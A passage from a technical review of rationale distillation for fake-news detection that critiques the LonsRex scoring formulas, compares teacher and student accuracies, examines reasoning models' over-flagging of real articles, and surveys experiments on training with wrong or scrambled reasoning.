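The minus sign in the second formula is odd. The shark rationale has only three steps, so this example uses the best two instead. They give "false" 95%, which makes sufficiency 0.05 and self-attribution 0.11. Another rationale with the same necessity, whose best steps gave only 45%, would have a sufficiency of −0.69 and a self-attribution of 0.20. The formula gives a higher score to the rationale whose best steps can't support the verdict. Wang and colleagues say they want rationales with a compact set of sufficient steps, and also that this term should penalise redundancy, but as printed the term only penalises redundancy.

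The third score compares rationales for the same claim. LonsRex groups their steps into perspectives, such as the reliability of the source, and assumes that a perspective matters more if it appears often and has a large effect. With K rationales, and Δ as the effect of removing a perspective from one of them,

perspective score = −(1/K) × Σ ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

A perspective's score is a sum over the rationales that contain it, and a rationale's cross-rationale score is the sum of its perspectives' scores. Every perspective score is negative. With three rationales and Δ = 0.4, a perspective found in one rationale scores −0.17 and a perspective found in all three scores −0.51. A rationale therefore scores highest when it has few perspectives and they are rare, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

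This seems to happen because the derivation drops a baseline term, the probability of the verdict before anyone reads the rationale. If both verdicts start at 50%, restoring this term adds ln 2 for each rationale in the sum, and the two scores become +0.06 and +0.18. The experiments may have used a correct version of the formula. Wang and colleagues rank rationales by the average of the self-attribution and cross-rationale scores and don't test either score separately, so we can't tell from their results which one works.

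*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes LonsRex, which keeps steps that many candidate rationales share and removes rare ones. Like voting, it can't remove errors that the rationales share, and its three teachers may make the same errors because they are all Qwen3 models.

### Comparison with the correct-answer filter

Wang and colleagues collected about 316,000 labelled claims from public datasets and had each teacher write one rationale per claim, 948,000 in all. About 598,000 passed the correct-answer filter, and LonsRex kept 200,000. The students learned to write a rationale and then a verdict.

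On four test sets, the average of accuracy and the F1 scores for both classes rose from 62.3 to 82.1 for a student with 4 billion parameters, from 60.8 to 80.5 for one with 1.5 billion, and from 48.3 to 77.7 for one with 2 billion. The mean gain is 23 points. The lower figures are for the students before training, with a step-by-step prompt, so the gain includes everything they learned from 200,000 labelled examples. With a better prompt and no training, the largest student scored 69.9.

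The comparison with other training sets is more informative. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four test sets. Every training set except LonsRex's uses only the correct-answer filter.

| Source of the rationales | Number | 4B student | 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| LonsRex's selection from all three teachers | 200,000 | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 197,000 | 78.0% | 79.1% |
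| Qwen3-235B | 200,000 | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| All three teachers | 598,000 | 75.8% | 77.4% |

LonsRex beat the full set of correct rationales by 7.3 and 4.4 points with a third of the data. Poor rationales may be only part of the reason the full set did badly. The full set combines the three single-teacher sets, yet the 4B student did worse with it than with any of them. With three sets combined and six training passes, a student could be trained on the same claim 18 times, which makes overfitting more likely.

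LonsRex beat the best single teacher by 4.3 and 2.8 points, with matching amounts of data. These leads amount to about 87 and 44 more correct answers on 2,149 test articles, and the first is too large to be explained by the choice of articles. LonsRex's selection is filtered and also mixes rationales from three teachers, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training a student on a random 200,000 of the 598,000 correct rationales would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

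### Why some reasoning models call too much "fake"

Wang and colleagues also tested larger models without training them. These are the accuracies with a plain prompt and no evidence from outside the article. MultiDis and EUDisinfo contain only claims published after January 2024.

| Model | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.0% | 87.9% | 90.0% | 84.1% |
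| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 84.9% | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.1% | 57.5% | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 87.3% | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| LonsRex, 4B student | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Calling everything real | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 67.1% |

The student performs about as well as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. Surprisingly, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, did worse on three of the four sets than a system that labels everything real. Its scores on PolitiFact++ imply that it labeled about 56% of the real articles fake, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

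Wang and colleagues attribute this to "over-verification". Reasoning models check more points and often judge an article fake because of one suspicious point. If each check independently has a 3% chance of a false alarm, 14% of real articles will have at least one after five checks, and 46% after 20. In one example, gpt-oss-120b rejected a real article about coral bleaching partly because the phrase "very very severe" seemed informal. A small Qwen reasoning model wrote 5,363 tokens about the same article and rejected it over a single statistic.

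A teacher with this lean also produces an imbalance in the training labels when its rationales are filtered for correct answers. The teacher from earlier is right about 95% of false posts and 45% of true ones, so on an even mix, 68% of the rationales that pass the filter are for false posts (0.95 out of 1.40). This may partly explain why gpt-oss-120b's correct rationales produced the worst students of any teacher, with average accuracies of 66.2% and 64.0%.

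But not all reasoning models lean this way. On all four sets, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, missed a larger share of the fake articles than it wrongly flagged of the real ones. The prompt matters too. When Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to look for persuasion techniques first, its average score rose from 61.1 to 74.1.

gpt-oss-120b judges claims well when it is given evidence. *LiveFact* (2026) gave 18 models claims about events from November 2025, along with the titles, sources and dates of related web pages, and asked whether each claim was real, fake or ambiguous. With pages from up to three days after the event, gpt-oss-120b was right 81.8% of the time, close to Qwen3-235B (82.1%) and ahead of GPT-5.1 (81.0%) and GPT-5.2 (77.3%). A model has less reason to judge a claim on suspicion alone when it can check the details that seem suspicious.

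Newer commercial models also differ in how readily they call a story fake when they have no evidence. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four of them 1,421 real celebrity stories. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the stories fake and DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% fake, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. On real hard news, the rates were 12.1% for GPT-5.2 and 7.4% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the only model for which Lai measured the share of fake stories caught, which was 51.3%, so the low error rates of Claude and Gemini could partly reflect a tendency to label stories real.

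Telling the model that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected about half of DeepSeek's false alarms. For GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 and caused seven new ones, so a fix for one teacher's bias may not work for another. A newer teacher doesn't always judge better, either. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o had almost the same weighted F1 on cancer misinformation from Reddit, 0.885 and 0.888, but GPT-5.5 detected 91% of the misinformation and GPT-4o detected 97%.

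### Persuasive false steps

A step score measures how far a step shifts the scoring model's prediction, whether or not the step is true. In the shark example, the weather service's denial gets a positive score of 0.18 even if the teacher invented it, and LonsRex would rank it above the true remark that sharks live off the coast. A step that only states a verdict can also score well, and LonsRex's student often writes "Verdict: Real" after a single check.

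The coral article compares the bleaching it reports with a record set in 2017, so it must be about a later event. Yet the student wrote in its rationale that the statistics were accurate figures from 2016–2017 and that a quotation matched public statements from those years. The student correctly labeled the article real, but these confirmations were made up. The correct-answer filter would accept the rationale, even though confident confirmations are the kind of step that sways a model.

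Wang and colleagues had rationales rated for how misleading, informative and readable they were, and the students' scores were close to those of larger models. However, the rater, Qwen3-235B, was also one of the teachers. A rationale counted as misleading if it pointed away from the true label, and none of the ratings measured factual accuracy.

### Choosing by what helps the student

LonsRex scores steps, but an engineer can also score a whole rationale by its effect on the student. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, call their measure rationale difficulty:

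difficulty = perplexity of the right answer with the rationale / perplexity of the right answer without it

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so for an answer of one token it is one divided by the answer's probability. If a rationale raises that probability from 50% to 80%, the difficulty is 1.25/2 = 0.625, and lower values are better. Like CoPeD's weighting, the measure depends on the student's probabilities, so different students can receive different rationales.

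Yan and colleagues first remove some rationales with wrong answers, then drop near-duplicates until six remain per question, and finally keep the three with the lowest difficulty. With GPT-3 as the teacher, a student with 250 million parameters scored an average of 6.0 points higher across eight tasks than when it was trained on unselected rationales. Two-thirds of that gain came from one task, a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects.

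In an ablation with a smaller student, selection by difficulty helped with dates and arithmetic but made no difference on that puzzle or on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions also used to test SCOTT. StrategyQA is the closest of these tasks to labelling posts true or false, so the result isn't encouraging for misinformation detection.

LonsRex can keep a rationale that reaches a wrong conclusion if the rationale makes the right answer more likely. Yan and colleagues pair such rationales with the true answer in training. Allowing them raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on four tasks. Training on the teacher's own answers instead of the true ones lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points.

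*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) instead selects, from the traces with correct answers, the one the student would be most likely to write. A student can imitate familiar reasoning more reliably, and the dementia experiments showed how much harm poor imitation can do. But *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* found that selection by likelihood can favour repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Neither criterion tests whether a rationale is true, and one that repeats a student's mistaken belief may be both helpful and familiar to that student.

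### Learning from several teachers

TinyLLM keeps the rationales of more than one teacher without choosing between them. *Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) used two teachers, FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion, and showed both models the correct answers. It trained the student as in Distilling step-by-step, but with a separate rationale loss and weight for each teacher.

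The two teachers have different strengths. FLAN-T5 correctly answered 68% of a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for LLaMA, but LLaMA led 79% to 58% on questions about everyday physical tasks. The largest student, with 780 million parameters, averaged 73.9% on six datasets, compared with 66.1% for Distilling step-by-step with one teacher.

The second teacher explains only part of that lead. Average accuracy fell by 2.0 points when Tian and colleagues took several rationales from the stronger teacher instead of using both teachers. It fell by a similar amount when they removed the worked examples from the teachers' prompts, or when they stopped showing the teachers the answers.

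In one science question, FLAN-T5's rationale was wrong and LLaMA's was right, and the student answered correctly. Tian and colleagues say the student filtered out the noise from FLAN-T5. But nothing in the training compares the two rationales, and each teacher's weight is the same for every question, so the student has no direct way to learn which teacher to trust on each question. A more modest explanation is that the teachers make different errors, which partly cancel out in training, as shared errors would not. Tian and colleagues leave the problem of conflicting rationales to future work.

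## Whether rationales add anything to labels

Filters and extra teachers are worth using only if a student trained with rationales beats one trained on labels alone. The ablations of ARG, ExplainHM and L-Defense don't show whether it does, because the gains are small or the versions compared differ in more than their use of rationales.

In a cleaner comparison from 2022, Li and colleagues trained T5-base on the same labelled questions with and without explanations from GPT-3, five times each. They tried three ways of prompting GPT-3 and three ways of training on its explanations, and all nine combinations beat labels alone on all three datasets. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 58.1% to an average of 59.8%, or about nine more correct answers out of 500. The nine results aren't independent confirmations, because they share one baseline and one set of test questions.

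### Eleven teachers and a spacecraft hinge

*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) found the opposite. The study trained student models to diagnose faults in a motor-driven hinge that unfolds parts of a spacecraft. A simulator produced 8,000 labelled training records of motor current, temperature and other measurements. For each record, the student predicts the type of fault, its severity, the remaining life and the right maintenance action, and its score is the macro-F1 averaged over these four predictions.

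Eleven teacher models received records with the correct labels and wrote a few pieces of evidence and a paragraph of reasoning for each record. A filter rejected outputs that had the wrong format, quoted a number missing from the record, changed a label or mentioned that the teacher had been given the labels. Each student, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained on one teacher's rationales that passed the filter and on 2,400 records with labels only. The table shows six of the 11 teachers.

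| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Passed the filter | Rationales used | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.503 | 82% | 2,044 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.383 | 86% | 687 | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.422 | 97% | 778 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.582 | 99% | 122 | 0.589 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 0.202 | 22% | 178 | 0.536 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.489 | 88% | 169 | 0.390 |
| None (8,000 labels) | – | – | 0 | 0.868 |

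Teachers that scored higher on their own diagnoses didn't tend to produce students that scored higher. Across the nine teachers with complete tests, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The student's score was also only weakly correlated with the share of rationales that passed the filter (0.17), but it was strongly correlated with the number that passed (0.92).

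That last figure is weaker evidence about teachers than it seems. Sun and colleagues set a different generation target for each teacher to control costs, so a teacher could have supplied few rationales only because they asked it for few. Each rationale also came with its record's labels, so students given more rationales also had more labelled data.

The label-only model beat the best student by about 9 points, far more than chance would explain with 800 test records. But it trained on all 8,000 labelled records, while the best student trained on at most 4,444 (2,400 with labels only and 2,044 with rationales). The extra data could account for some or all of the gap.

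One comparison suggests that the amount of training data doesn't explain the whole 9-point gap. The student of DeepSeek-V3 was trained on at most 3,087 labelled records and the student of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on up to 44% more, yet their scores differ by only 0.007. If returns stayed that small up to 8,000 records, more data wouldn't close the gap. This is weak evidence, however, because the two students had different teachers and Sun and colleagues trained each only once. Training a label-only model on the best student's own records would have been a direct test.

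The teachers needed the labels to write their rationales, so the label-only model shows what an engineer who already has 8,000 labels could get without paying for a teacher. Nobody trained a student on all 8,000 labels and the rationales together, so the result doesn't show that rationales are useless.

Students trained on rationales without the extra label-only records did very badly. The student of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.767 to 0.375, although it also had far fewer training examples. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees and uses no language model, scored 0.904. The students' advantage over XGBoost is that they give evidence with each diagnosis, and at least 99.6% of the numbers they quoted were in the record. Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the reasoning was right or that the quoted numbers led to the diagnosis.

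### Where rationales help and where they hurt

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study that compared the two kinds of training on equal numbers of labelled examples. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with 20,000 examples for each task. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. The student model wrote its rationale before its answer.

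Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They helped most in maths, where accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four datasets, and they also helped with school science questions. They seem to have helped on CREAK too, the true-or-false claims also used to test SCOTT, since the paper groups it with maths and science in a later experiment. Accuracy at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings.

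Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

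A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30. On 12 of the 18 tasks, training with rationales gave a lower calibration error than training on labels alone. On the four maths sets and the harder science set, the average fell from 0.506 to 0.059.

Changes in accuracy and calibration were closely related across tasks. The improvement in calibration was about 0.75 times the change in accuracy, plus 0.046, so calibration got worse where accuracy fell by more than about 6 points. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if an overconfident model's confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy reduces its calibration error by a point.

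Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to the difficulty of the task. Their fitted line for accuracy is

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with labels alone

(The paper prints a plus sign, which contradicts the trend it describes.) By this formula, rationales help when a label-only student is right less than about 84% of the time. The rule is too simple, because a student that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points whatever the rationales contain. Writing out the steps also helps a model reach the answer in maths, so difficulty isn't the only thing that sets maths apart.

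In a control experiment on three of the tasks, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a row of meaningless placeholder tokens, and accuracy returned to about the label-only level. So the rationales had hurt accuracy because of their content, not their length or the delay before the answer.

The teacher's rationales don't seem to have been the problem. GPT-4o judged 359 of 360 sampled rationales helpful, though it was shown the right answers and may have been too generous. The student's rationales were much worse. In 100 cases that a label-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong, 57% of the rationales were illogical, 18% missed the point and 23% restated the question. For example, the student classified a story about a Sun Microsystems conference as business because it mentioned a company's decisions, when the right category was science and technology. The dementia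 study found the same pattern, with a student trained on sound rationales producing misleading ones.

### Shortcuts that survive the explanation

Rationales might at least teach a student to rely on good reasons. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with rationales written by people. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without being a reason for it. For example, in one set of sentence pairs, the word "sleeping" often appears when the second sentence contradicts the first.

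The researchers trained models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label and then a rationale. They compared these models with label-only models on ordinary test questions and on a "hard" subset, where shortcuts point to the wrong label. With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised the accuracy of one model, BART-large, by 1.1 points overall and 2.0 points on the hard subset. With much larger training sets, rationales made most of the models worse on the hard subset of sentence pairs. A student model can evidently learn to write good explanations while relying on a shortcut for the label.

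Ross and colleagues also shuffled the rationales, so that each example had a rationale written for a different one. With the shuffled rationales, BART-large did 0.6 points worse than with labels alone, and 2.5 points worse on the hard subset. In this case, the gain from rationales depended on their content.

The type of rationale mattered too. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right option was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and explanations that did both lowered it by 2.3. The model had to learn to write these explanations, so the result isn't evidence against giving a student model opposing rationales to read.

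### Training on wrong or scrambled reasoning

Several experiments have deliberately damaged the reasoning to see how much accuracy the student loses. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long maths solutions. The table gives the model's average accuracy on four maths tests.

| Solutions used in training | Average accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
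|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% | – |
| Right answers | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% | 74% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | None |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% | None |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Wrong answers did far less harm than shuffling, but they still removed about a quarter of the gain. The size of that loss is uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 questions, which alone gives the average a standard error of nearly 3 points. The original model could already solve 85% of the problems in one of the tests. The training probably taught it habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake, which a model can learn even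 from examples with false sums.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this tolerance in *Shape of Thought*. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on solutions from a larger Gemma. Its accuracy on competition maths was 23% after training on solutions with right answers and 19% with wrong ones. Training on solutions written by people gave only 17%, perhaps because their style was less familiar to the model.

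The researchers read ten of the wrong solutions and found that six had only minor problems. So they also had the teacher write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas, and mixed these with the ones that had right answers. Accuracy fell to 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. The original model had scored 12%, so training only on completely flawed solutions made it less accurate.

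Neither of these studies included a student trained on answers alone, but *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) did. Each question came with a text that contained the answer. The correct reasoning named the type of question and the relevant fact, and the incorrect reasoning got both wrong. The final answer was right in every training example. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

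| Questions and student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
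| Simple stories, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Scores were 3 to 8 points lower with incorrect reasoning than with correct reasoning in four rows, and 1 to 11 points higher in the other three. But correct reasoning did worse than answers alone in five of the seven rows, so in those rows it gave no benefit that incorrect reasoning could remove.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the student models copied the form of the reasoning and ignored its meaning. This is hard to judge because, in their own measurements on the web searches, students trained on wrong facts named the right fact more often than students trained on right facts did. Either the check was too lenient or the "incorrect" facts weren't always incorrect.

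Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided that problem by using artificial maths questions in which a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch on questions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on similar and longer ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reasoning in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
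|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Sound | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The model that wrote no reasoning (first row) scored higher than 81.7%, so reasoning from the wrong problem was slightly harmful. Without that comparison, the 81.7% would look like impressive robustness. Partly scrambled reasoning was far better than none on the longer problems, because most of each solution was still intact.

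### Robust students or useless content

These results could mean either that student models learn well from sound reasoning despite some errors in it, or that something other than the content of the reasoning helped them.

The maths experiments mostly support the first reading. Students kept much of the benefit when the damage was partial and lost most or all of it when the damage was complete. The second reading better fits Bhambri and colleagues' question answering and many of the tasks on which Zhu and colleagues found a loss. On these tasks, a student can find the answer without reasoning in words.

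Labelling posts or memes probably falls somewhere in between. In the chatbot-safety tests by Alderete and colleagues, a reason written for the wrong prompt gave about two-fifths of the benefit of a reason written for the right prompt, so only part of the gain came from the reason's content.

None of these experiments tested rationales with a consistent bias. Random digits and shuffled steps don't push a student model towards a particular answer, and Bhambri and colleagues kept every final answer correct. That students can tolerate scrambled maths is therefore no evidence that they would resist a teacher model whose false rationales all argue that striking claims are fake.

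### Controls for a convincing test

A test that rationales improve a student needs at least five controls.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A student trained on labels alone | The student learned the task from the labels |
| The same labelled examples for both students | One student had more data |
| Rationales shuffled among posts with the same label | Any text that hints at the label would have helped |
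| Several training runs of each version | One run was lucky |
| Posts on which the teacher's slant misleads | Higher average accuracy hides a new bias |

The label-only student also needs the same amount of tuning as the student trained on rationales and, as far as possible, the same amount of training. Rationales written to fit a known label need to be shuffled only among posts with the same label. This keeps the information about the label but removes the reasons specific to each post, so any advantage the original rationales have over the shuffled ones must come from those reasons.

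Suppose rationales raise a student's accuracy on false posts from 80% to 90% and lower it on true posts from 80% to 74%. On an even mix, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, which would look like a success. But the student has also picked up the teacher's bias towards answering "false". To detect this, an engineer can collect true posts that the teacher classifies as false and compare the student trained with rationales to the label-only student on them. The label-only student is needed here too because these posts may simply be hard, and a student could get them wrong without having learned the bias.

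The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. If exactly one of the two students is right on 10% of posts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/n) for n posts. Detecting a true gain of two points with 80% probability then takes about 2,000 posts. The meme test sets used for Mr.Harm and ExplainHM have at most 500.

Ross and colleagues came closest to this standard. They used the same labelled examples for both kinds of student, trained each version at least five times, shuffled the rationales and tested on a subset where shortcuts fail. However, they shuffled without regard to the labels, and people had written the rationales, so they could not test for a teacher model's slant. They trained more than 700 models, but these were about the size of the students in Mr.Harm and ExplainHM, and testing one such system would take only a few dozen.
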